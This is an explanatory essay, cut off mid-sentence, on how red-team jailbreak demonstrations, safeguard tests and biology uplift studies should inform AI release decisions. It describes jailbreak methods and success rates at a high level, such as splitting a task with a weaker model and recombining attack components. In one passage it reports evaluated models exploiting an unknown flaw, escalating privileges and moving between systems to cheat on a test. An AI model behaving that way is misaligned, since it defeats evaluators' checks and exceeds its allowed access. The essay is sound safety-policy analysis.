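# Evidentiary standards for turning AI red-team demonstrations into release decisions

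## Red teaming, safeguards and the decision to release

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI model, or the protections around it, fail. Before a company releases a large language model, its staff and outside contractors spend days or weeks trying to get dangerous help from it, such as code for breaking into a computer network or guidance on producing a pathogen. They usually get some, and record it. Somebody then has to decide whether to delay the release, limit it to certain users or have engineers fix the weakness. The finding might also change nothing, because anyone could have found the same information in a library.

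There is no settled rule for how a red-team demonstration should affect the decision to release a model. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, pointed out in 2026 that developers and governments lacked even an agreed way of describing how serious such a finding is. Wrongly releasing a model and wrongly blocking one both cause harm. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who repair them as well as those who exploit them, so blocking it takes a useful tool away from defenders too.

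### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

Asking whether a model is dangerous combines two questions: what the model can do, and whether an attacker can get it to do it. Developers test these separately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the usual procedure among the Forum's members, which are large AI developers. They first test whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the company named in advance, such as being able to give substantial help with a chemical or biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, meaning anything that stops a capable model from giving harmful help. It then tests whether the safeguards work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

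Testers turn off a model's safeguards as far as they can before measuring its capabilities. They often use a version with little or no training to refuse, which developers call "helpful-only" or "low-refusal", because a refusal would look the same in the scores as not knowing the answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that even attackers with few resources can currently get past refusals, so a test that stops when the model refuses will understate the danger. Using a helpful-only version does not fully solve the problem, as Anthropic found that one recent model's version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks.

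These tests vary widely in the time and effort they take. Comparing a new model with an older one on standard question sets takes days. Checking whether the new model removes a specific obstacle that experts think holds attackers back takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulating long stretches of an attack from end to end measures risk most directly, but the Frontier Model Forum considers it so demanding that it may not be feasible for every model. Developers are therefore least likely to have the best evidence when they want to release a model.

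Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much results from the two sorts of test can differ. Both are the same model, offered to the general public as Fable, with extra safeguards around biology and hacking, and to vetted users as Mythos, with looser ones. With safeguards off, the model wrote a full working exploit (code that turns a software flaw into a break-in) in 245 of 250 attempts. The targets were known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, running without some of its normal defences.

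An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested the safeguards by trying to make Fable reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Fable alone never produced a complete working exploit, but in four sessions the testers got one by asking Fable for harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the crucial steps. Anthropic discounted those four cases because it expects weaker models to do about as well without Fable's help. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk with a release minus the risk without it, and Anthropic presents it as an expectation rather than a measured result.

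The same model weights had a 98 percent success rate in one test and no unaided success in another. Anyone looking at a recording of a harmful output needs to know which version produced it.

### Layers of safeguards, and ways past them

Most developers start with refusal training. They show the model examples of declining dangerous requests, then reward it for answers that human or AI graders prefer. This changes the model's behavior but not its underlying ability. The Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens, can undo refusal training. Some developers also filter hazardous material out of the training data, but much of that material is biology and computer science that doctors and security engineers need, and a model may piece together what the filter removed.

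Classifiers are separate detectors that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Fable's hacking classifier works in two steps. A small detector that uses little compute monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to hacking. A second language model then examines that traffic, and the two results together determine whether to block it. The developer has to choose how broadly the classifier blocks. Anthropic set Fable's to block broadly, leaving what the company calls a "safety margin". The classifier therefore stops some requests from honest users that Anthropic would rather allow, so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

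On most interfaces, a request that triggers the classifiers goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes from this that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. That is true only if the classifiers fire, so the conclusion depends heavily on the results of attempts to get around them.

Monitoring catches some of what the classifiers miss. The developer searches its logs for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as one person splitting a dangerous task into many innocent-looking questions, and can then close accounts. Human reviewers handle ambiguous cases better than software, but they are slow. The developer also limits access to the riskier functions, checking who customers are and what they want the model for before granting it.

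Each layer of safeguards sometimes fails, and testers find the failures easily when they face one layer at a time. In Anthropic's own test, with the production classifiers off and no standing instructions, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67 percent of clearly harmful single requests. With the instructions that the Claude.ai website adds, the figure was 99.53 percent. The grading was strict, and the failures include answers that discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail. Still, a failure rate of about one in twenty is high enough for a tester to easily get a screenshot of a failure.

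A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It is narrow if it unlocks one behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk based on two years of testing with most of the leading developers, Davies contrasts a model that once said something toxic with a recipe that reliably yields accurate, harmful information over many exchanges. The difference matters because serious harm usually takes many steps, and an attacker with a narrow jailbreak may have to find a new one for each step. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* warns that even a limited jailbreak can be dangerous in a high-risk field.

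Davies reports a 100 percent success rate at finding universal jailbreaks in frontier models, although the work has become much harder. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a toolkit that automatically recombines the building blocks of known attacks. Several hundred thousand prompts produced no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models tested. This is evidence that those models resist automated attacks built from known parts, but weaker evidence that they would resist a patient specialist with a new idea. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance, and thinks it likely that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks. If that is right, a rule that blocks release over any jailbreak would block every model on the market.

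### The decisions available

The person deciding has more to choose from than yes and no.

| Decision | What happens | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Short hold | The developer postpones release for days or weeks to run more tests | Yes, though the lost time is gone |
| Fix | Engineers retrain the model or adjust a classifier, then repeat the attack | Yes |
| Release to vetted users | Only people and organisations that pass a check get access | Yes, by closing accounts |
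| Staged release | Access widens from one group to the next | Yes, at each stage |
| Full release on the developer's servers | Anyone can sign up, and the safeguards stay in place | Mostly; users keep what they have already obtained |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches off access | Yes, by restoring it |
| Publication of weights | Anyone can download the model and run it | No |

Developers combine these options. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. OpenAI used several of the options for one model, GPT-6 Astra. Before release, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in its safety policy. It then planned to open Astra's most advanced security functions to a group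 of testers first and to a wider defensive programme later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated September 3, confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and announced the model's broad release that day.

Crossing a capability threshold did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model, but it led the company to isolate the model more tightly, monitor it more widely and run repeated rounds of jailbreak testing and repair. OpenAI also re-ran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they were still blocked. Anthropic responded similarly to a less clear result. It could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it treated the model as if it would and applied the matching protections. This put the burden of proof on showing that the model would not provide such help.

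Withdrawal is rarer, but a developer can take a hosted model offline within hours. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users on June 12, when the US government imposed export controls on them, and restored access on July 1.

When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its parameters. The download does not include the classifiers that run on the developer's servers, and anyone with a copy can train the model to stop refusing requests. *Security Stress Test* found that an older, publicly known bypass worked unchanged on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A developer can correct such a flaw in its next model, but it cannot patch the copies people have already downloaded. The capability test with safeguards off is therefore arguably the only test that matters much for an open-weight release.

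Reversibility also protects against less than the table suggests. The Frontier Model Forum observes that being able to withdraw a model mainly helps with harms that build up gradually, and does little against sudden, severe ones. Someone who obtained a working exploit before the withdrawal still has it afterward. And if a thief copies the weights from the developer's servers, the release becomes irreversible without anyone having decided that it should.

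### Three kinds of evidence

Suppose a company wants to know whether Heron, a model it has built, would help people break into computer networks. Heron and its results are invented.

A demonstration is a recorded case of a model producing a harmful or forbidden output, which proves that the model can do so. For example, a tester gets a model called Heron to write a working program that steals passwords from an outdated mail server.

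An uplift study is an experiment that measures uplift, which is how much better people with the model do than a control group without it. Sixty computing students attempt a practice break-in, and 15 of the 30 with Heron succeed, compared with 9 of the 30 who have only a search engine.

A realistic-attacker trial imitates the skills, time, money and obstacles of a real attacker, with or without a control group. For example, four people with the budget of a small criminal gang get six weeks, ordinary customer accounts that the company can close, and a replica of a hospital network monitored by a security team. They break in during the fifth week, mostly because of a reused password that they found without Heron's help.

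All of these results could be true of Heron at once. An official might well block the model after seeing only the recording, but might approve it after seeing only the trial.

### Who decides

The developer usually decides whether to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum describes an arrangement in which one team runs the tests and designated decision-makers, usually outside that team, decide whether to release the model and take formal responsibility for the remaining risk. This separation is meant to shield testers from the pressure of a launch date, but the decision stays within the company. Anthropic brings in outside testers whose findings inform its launch decisions, but it ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, against thresholds from its own policy.

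Governments are increasingly involved in testing models before release, often at developers' invitation. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests unreleased models when developers give it access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the Trump administration had asked American companies not to share such models with the institute but dropped the request in October. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed its own framework in August for testing advanced models' hacking abilities. Developers take part by choice, but the June export controls on Fable 5 had already shown that the US government could also compel them. The White House did not publish the framework, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains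 hidden* (2026) reported, so outsiders could not check what test result would lead officials to object to a release.

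## What a single harmful output proves

A recording of a harmful output proves that one version of a model produced that output at least once, in response to a particular input. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may not produce it again. The version includes the classifiers and instructions around the model that day, which the developer can change at any time. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its refusal tracker change from day to day, which suggests that developers keep adjusting their safeguards.

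Headlines tend to imply more than a harmful output proves. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates as high as 88 percent. Those chatbots' filters clearly fail, but concluding that anyone is in more danger as a result requires several further claims.

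### From the output to the harm

The argument that a harmful output will lead to real harm has five premises:

1. The output is correct, and complete enough to use.
2. The attacker could not have got equally good help elsewhere.
3. A real attacker could get the same output.
4. The lack of this help was what held the attacker back.
5. Later defences fail to stop the attack.

A model that stops refusing may still give wrong answers. Dangerous answers are hard to check, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used harmless questions. They made models refuse mathematics and biology questions with known answers, jailbroke the models and graded their answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses, so a drop from 90 percent correct to 45 percent is a tax of 50 percent. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while the worst reduced it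 by 92 percent.

More capable models lose less of their performance when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an average loss of 33.1 percent for Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, against 7.7 percent for the much more capable Opus 4.6. They advise developers not to rely on this loss for safety. However, Opus 4.6 lost 40 percent in a preliminary test on a longer task that required it to act as an agent. A short factual answer from a jailbroken frontier model is therefore probably close to the best the model can do, while there is more reason to doubt a long plan. The best evidence that an output is correct is an expert's assessment or, for software, a test run. For example, anyone can check Heron's password-stealing program by running it against a copy of the old mail server.

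When a report claims that an attacker could not get the help elsewhere, the usual objection is that the information is already online. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* therefore made it a design principle to measure risk as improvement over existing resources. Anthropic has replied that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a website cannot help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. One way to test this is to ask a model questions that a search engine cannot answer. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes a virology test written for this purpose, on which expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent in their own specialities. A model that scores much higher offers help that a web search does not, although another AI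 model may offer the same help.

Professional testers are also better at breaking models than most attackers are. Gray Swan, which runs public competitions in attacking AI models, lists 4,508 participants on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, of whom 1,179, about one in four, broke a model. But one person can post a working recipe for everyone else, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that a simple search turns up the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes. Developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, as AI Frontiers notes, so a public recipe may not work for long. To support this premise, people of ordinary skill should repeat the result several times, using ordinary accounts on the version customers use.

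The premise about what held the attacker back is the hardest to settle, especially in biology, where an attacker also needs equipment, materials, time and practical laboratory skill, and may lack all of them. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues, by contrast, that an impenetrable literature and strict access rules used to limit this skill to a small group, and that models which outscore virologists on a written test could turn amateurs into capable attackers. The two views differ on whether good written advice can replace practice at the bench, which no written test can resolve. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* breaks one scenario, a lone attacker engineering a virus to cause an epidemic, into premises to find where experts disagree. Uplift studies provide more direct evidence. In the invented Heron trial, the intruders got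 in with a reused password they had found themselves, so they had not needed Heron's password stealer.

Finally, someone inside or outside the company may still stop the attack. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company blocked them voluntarily, and that DNA order screening and federal rules on risky research have gaps. A demonstration provides little evidence about these defences if the developer agreed beforehand not to close the testers' accounts. A better test leaves the monitoring on and records how long the testers keep their access.

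An official who gives each of the five premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole argument about 33 percent. That is far from proof, but it would be alarming if the harm were an epidemic. The figure also covers only one output and one route to harm, and a dangerous model would offer many. In the Cisco case, the attack took five turns of conversation, which suggests that an ordinary attacker could repeat the result. The success rate does not settle the other four premises.

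### Refuting a claim and showing danger

A single demonstration can disprove a claim about safeguards. If a developer states that its safeguards stop the model from helping with chemical weapons, one verified case of such help refutes the statement, even if the tester was unusually skilled or the same help was available in a library.

What a single harmful output proves depends on how much the developer claimed. If a company claimed only that jailbreaks would be slow and expensive, one that took a specialist six weeks is consistent with that claim, but one that a student found in an afternoon refutes it. A useful claim therefore specifies the attacker's skill, time and budget, so that testers know what would count against it. Refuting the claim does not automatically mean blocking the model. The developer may be able to repair the safeguard, or may have to show that the model is acceptable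 without it.

Demonstrations are much weaker evidence that one model is more dangerous than another, because testers can produce them for nearly every model. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes a Gray Swan competition in which participants broke all 50 AI agents they attacked, with about one policy violation every 25 chats. The US standards agency NIST reports that in another competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against every model.

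### What a thousand failed attempts prove

Suppose instead that testers make 1,000 attempts to break a model and all of them fail. If each attempt independently succeeds with the same probability *p*, the probability of 1,000 failures is (1 − *p*)^1000. This equals 5 percent when *p* is about 0.3 percent. If *p* were higher, the testers would have had more than a 95 percent chance of at least one success, so 0.3 percent is the upper bound at 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

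At a success rate of 0.3 percent per attempt, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has about a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.997^500). The true rate might be far lower, or even zero, but 1,000 failed attempts are too few to show that. To be 95 percent confident that an attacker with 500 attempts has no more than a 1 percent chance of succeeding, testers would need about 150,000 attempts without a single success.

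These calculations treat attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed. But attackers read each refusal, change whatever seems to have caused it and try again, so their later attempts have better odds than their first. They can also refine an attack on a poorly monitored system and then use it on a well-defended one. Zou reports that 15 to 50 percent of attacks also work on different models.

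Testers' attempts may not be independent either. A developer learns little more from a thousand small variations on one bad idea than from a single attempt. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) recommends testing models with both single messages and longer conversations, and having a person review any model whose results on the two differ by more than 15 percentage points. Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. If the developer closes an account after ten suspicious requests, the attacker may never reach 500.

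### Measuring the cost of a break

Some organisations have started to measure how much effort it takes to break a model. The most detailed attempt comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that compared four leading models in July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The team collected 67 building blocks of known attacks, which combine into more than 100 million different attacks. They drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand.

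Each attack then went through up to three rounds in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. To pass the first round, it had to work on at least half of eight harmful requests. The second round used 24 new requests and the same pass mark. The third used all 72 requests in the domain, and an attack that worked on at least three quarters of them counted as a universal jailbreak.

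| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average spending per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expertise made a large difference. About 6 percent of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 percent of the expert's attacks.

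A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so the team also estimated the cost for someone who tries attacks in turn and stops at the first reliable one. The estimate was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. FAR.AI said in its announcement that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that drew out harmful information in every domain, which is hard to reconcile with the biology result.

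For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the team used the rule of three to calculate, with 95 percent confidence, that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This number depends partly on how long the testers searched, since ten times as many failed attacks would have raised it roughly tenfold without any change to the models. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible attacks. Finding no successes in 1,000 random draws is consistent with up to 0.3 percent of the 100 million combinations working, or 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

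The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they exclude attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which would have been too expensive to run at this scale. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, therefore describes the test as a minimum that any deployed model should pass. The automated graders may also have undercounted jailbreaks, since they missed 23.6 percent of the real ones in a sample that people checked by hand. The hand-checked answers from earlier Claude and GPT models contained no real jailbreaks, so the graders' miss rate on the better-defended models is unknown.

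Timm and colleagues did not assess whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. Their results bear mainly on how easily a real attacker could reproduce a harmful output, and only slightly on the other premises.

FAR.AI proposed turning the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered attack of the tested kinds can reliably get usable help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Because the standard requires only defences that other developers have described publicly and already use, failing it is strong evidence of poor engineering. Passing it shows only that a model resists common attacks. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when buying AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test more closely.

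This is a sensible use of demonstrations, because a universal jailbreak can refute the standard's specific claim. But the standard measures the quality of the safeguards, not how dangerous the model is, so a model too weak to help anyone could fail and an extremely capable one could pass. As a condition for release, it would need to be paired with a capability test.

Gray Swan's tracker measures how often single- and multi-message jailbreaks succeed against 54 models on chemical and biological misuse. Against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.9 percent of attempts succeeded on biology and 1.4 percent on chemistry. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 6.2 and 5.7 percent. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking Astra's biology safeguards within about 24 attempts and Neon's within about 11.

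In a Gray Swan competition in November 2026, participants tried to break 24 models and succeeded in between 0.3 percent of attempts (GPT-6.1 Terra) and 11.4 percent (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL). Even 1,000 failed attempts in a row would not rule out a break rate of about 0.3 percent, the lowest in the competition. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst on the tracker overall.

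Gray Swan's percentages and FAR.AI's prices measure different things. A single harmful answer raises Gray Swan's break rate, whereas FAR.AI counts only attacks that work on most requests in a domain. A model could therefore have a noticeable break rate and no known universal jailbreak. Neither measure includes the effort or money needed to carry out the attack that follows. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a call for hacking tests that would also record how much of either a model needs to complete a long attack on a realistic network.

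### When one output might be enough

An open-weight release leaves less to prove between a harmful output and actual harm, because an attacker can repeat the attack without being monitored by the developer or risking a ban. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the open-weight model in *Security Stress Test*, as an ordinary research tool to draft harmful requests for its leaderboard, so there is little doubt that a real attacker could reproduce such outputs. The evidence must still show that the outputs are correct, that they go beyond what the attacker already had, and that they supply something the attacker was missing. One output could be enough if it also established those points.

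A working exploit for an unknown flaw in widely used software comes close to proving on its own that a model is dangerous. Testers can run it to confirm that it works, nobody could have looked it up, and an attacker can use it without a laboratory or much further skill. A design for a new pathogen would be much harder to judge, because testers cannot safely or legally make the pathogen to find out whether the design works. The official may therefore have to decide on release without knowing whether the output is correct.

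Something like the software case happened during an evaluation of OpenAI's models in 2026. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, citing OpenAI's preliminary account, says the models exploited a previously unknown flaw, gained higher privileges and moved between systems to get information that helped them cheat on the test. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that some experts thought this might have crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. One way a model can meet that threshold is by being able to devise and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal and no human guidance. At that threshold, OpenAI's policy called for halting further development until the company had specified suitable safeguards.

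A single incident can settle a question like this, because the threshold concerns what a model is able to do. If the target was well defended and the attack was new, the model has the ability, however rarely it succeeds. The investigation should therefore focus on whether those two conditions were met.

That exploit stays dangerous until the software's maintainers fix the flaw and users install the fix, whether or not the model is released. After that, the recorded output is of little use to an attacker, and the case for holding back the model depends on whether, and how often, it can find more such flaws. Testers can learn this only by running it on other software.

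## Uplift studies: comparing people with and without the model

Uplift studies test whether a model's harmful output would help someone who already has a search engine, which a recording of the output does not show. They give the same task to people with the model and a control group without it.

### Expressing uplift as a number

In the invented Heron study, 15 of 30 students (50 percent) succeeded with the model and 9 of 30 (30 percent) succeeded without it. The uplift is 20 percentage points as a difference and about 1.7 as a ratio. Some papers give an odds ratio instead. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. They are 15/15 with the model and 9/21 without it, so the odds ratio is about 2.3.

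Ratios can look alarming when success is rare. If a model raises the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, the ratio is 4 but the difference is only 0.03 percentage points. To estimate harm, an official needs the difference, because multiplying it by the number of people who would try gives the expected number of extra successes. If 1,000 people tried, Heron's 20-point difference would mean 200 extra break-ins, while the 0.03-point difference would mean 0.3 extra successes.

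Researchers define uplift differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND, a research organisation, counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while Britain's AI Security Institute uses the term for help to bad actors in carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the word for one model's improvement over an earlier one, with no people involved. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish separate scores for people alone, the model alone and people using the model, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

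### Designing the comparison

Researchers should assign people to the groups at random. If volunteers chose their own group, the more skilled ones might pick the model, and researchers would mistake the effect of their skill for the effect of the model.

The participants should resemble the attackers of concern. Most studies in biology recruit novices, though they define "novice" differently. For an Amazon study reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) generally required at least one college course in the relevant science and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in it. They reasoned that people with no training could not act on a model's advice.

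The control group usually gets internet access without AI, which has become hard to arrange. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now mix in AI-written material, that participants may consult a chatbot after hours, and that people in the two groups may talk to each other. Each of these problems makes the groups more alike, which tends to hide uplift. Researchers could instead give the control group an older AI model, but that would measure what the new model adds to existing AI.

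As in other capability tests, leaving the model's safeguards on can make a refusal look like a lack of ability. A finding of no uplift could then stop being true as soon as someone publishes a jailbreak.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so the task has to be a harmless substitute. If it is too easy or the time limit too generous, the control group also succeeds, and if it is too hard, everyone fails. Researchers also have to choose the endpoint, which is the result that counts as success. Finishing the whole task is closest to real harm, but few novices may manage it. More will complete individual steps, but that is weaker evidence of danger.

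Researchers preregister the study, publishing the endpoint and planned analysis before they see the results, so that they cannot run twenty comparisons and report only the most striking one. They also blind the graders, who do not know which group produced the work they are grading. Participants do know whether they have a model, and this alone may change how confident they feel or how hard they work.

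### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The models ran without safety classifiers.

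The participants then worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, in a fully equipped laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that the staff set goals but gave no protocols. Participants had to find out how to do each task and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The trial used five tasks with low-risk materials to represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The preregistered main endpoint was completing the three "core" tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before passing them to graders, who did not know which group each sample came from. The team relaxed the success criterion for virus production after the trial, but before anyone involved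 in the analysis had learned who was in which group.

| Task | Success with models | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

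Four people with models completed the core tasks, as did five people without them. The P value was 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76 percent of the time. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with the models having lowered novices' success rate or more than doubled it.

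The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the group with models succeeded about six days earlier on average. That group also succeeded more often, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the gap in success rates was wider, at 80 percent with models and 63 percent without (P = 0.025). However, this was one of several comparisons, and the team did not adjust for how many it made.

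Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The group with models was ahead on 21 of them. A Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with prior assumptions, gave a probability of 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. That includes any benefit, however small. The 21 steps are not independent evidence, because nobody reaches a late step without passing the earlier ones.

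Pooling all five tasks, the team estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The same analysis estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, even though fewer people completed it with models than without, because it also uses results from the other tasks. This is reasonable if models help about equally with every task, but the transcripts give some reason to doubt that they do, since models often produced wrong DNA sequences and suggested wrong materials for the assembly task. The best interpretation is probably that models gave a modest benefit of uncertain size.

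### Larger gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study for SecureBio and the AI training data supplier Scale AI, found much more uplift. The researchers tested 57 novices using eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background worked on six sets, alternating between working with models and without them. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one coding task each, either with models or without.

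Models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets.

They also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert results. That comparison favours the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question while the experts had 15 to 30. The models' safeguards were on, and 89.6 percent of participants with models did not report difficulty getting past them. But the researchers inferred this from participants' written comments, so anyone who did not mention the safeguards counted as having no difficulty.

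The Amazon study tested planning, which falls between answering questions and doing laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues had 527 novices write plans for imagined chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased model and some with only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Uplift counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for plans written with the model from the start and for earlier plans revised with it.

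Only the radiological plans met this rule, and the biological ones raised the least concern. Yet in all four fields the experts rated between 19 and 69 percent of the model's instruction as at least equal to an expert's. A model can therefore give expert-level answers without measurably improving what novices produce. Amazon responded to the radiological result by retraining the model and updating its content filter before wider release, and a repeat of the study found no material uplift. Nobody carried out the plans, so the graders could only estimate whether they would work.

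### Why the results differ

Active Site's participants and Zhang's used largely the same models, so newer models cannot explain the gap between the laboratory and computer-based results. Chance is not a good explanation either, because Zhang's ratio of about 3.5 is above the upper end of Active Site's interval, 2.62.

The main reason is probably that a model can answer a written question by itself. In Zhang's study, models working alone often beat the novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49 percent and the assisted novices 25 percent, so the novices would have done better to copy its answers. Copying an answer isn't enough when working with living cells, because keeping them free of contamination takes practised hands and an eye for what healthy cells look like. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than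 any single model.

Novices also find it hard to notice when a model is wrong. A single wrong answer loses one mark on a test but can ruin a week's work in a laboratory. In the DNA task, the group with models asked for materials sooner than the control group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

Zhang's one exception, a long virology exercise, suggests another reason. The team gave all participants the key scientific paper, and those without models scored slightly higher than those with them (58 versus 53 percent). The researchers suspect that much of the models' usual advantage comes from helping people find the right source. The instructions accidentally left out a required section, so the result is only tentative evidence.

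The endpoints also differ. Zhang and colleagues counted hundreds of answers, whereas Active Site's main result depended on nine participants who succeeded. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised its success rate to 7.8 percent, above the 6.6 percent in the group without them.

A smaller laboratory study at Los Alamos National Laboratory is too weak to settle whether a model helps novices do laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it finished. If the model had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about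 a quarter of the time. After a second attempt the totals were four and three, although a chemical test confirmed the protein for only three and two. Experts also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

### How many people a study needs

A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect is real. For two groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂ with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the 95 percent confidence interval on the difference is roughly

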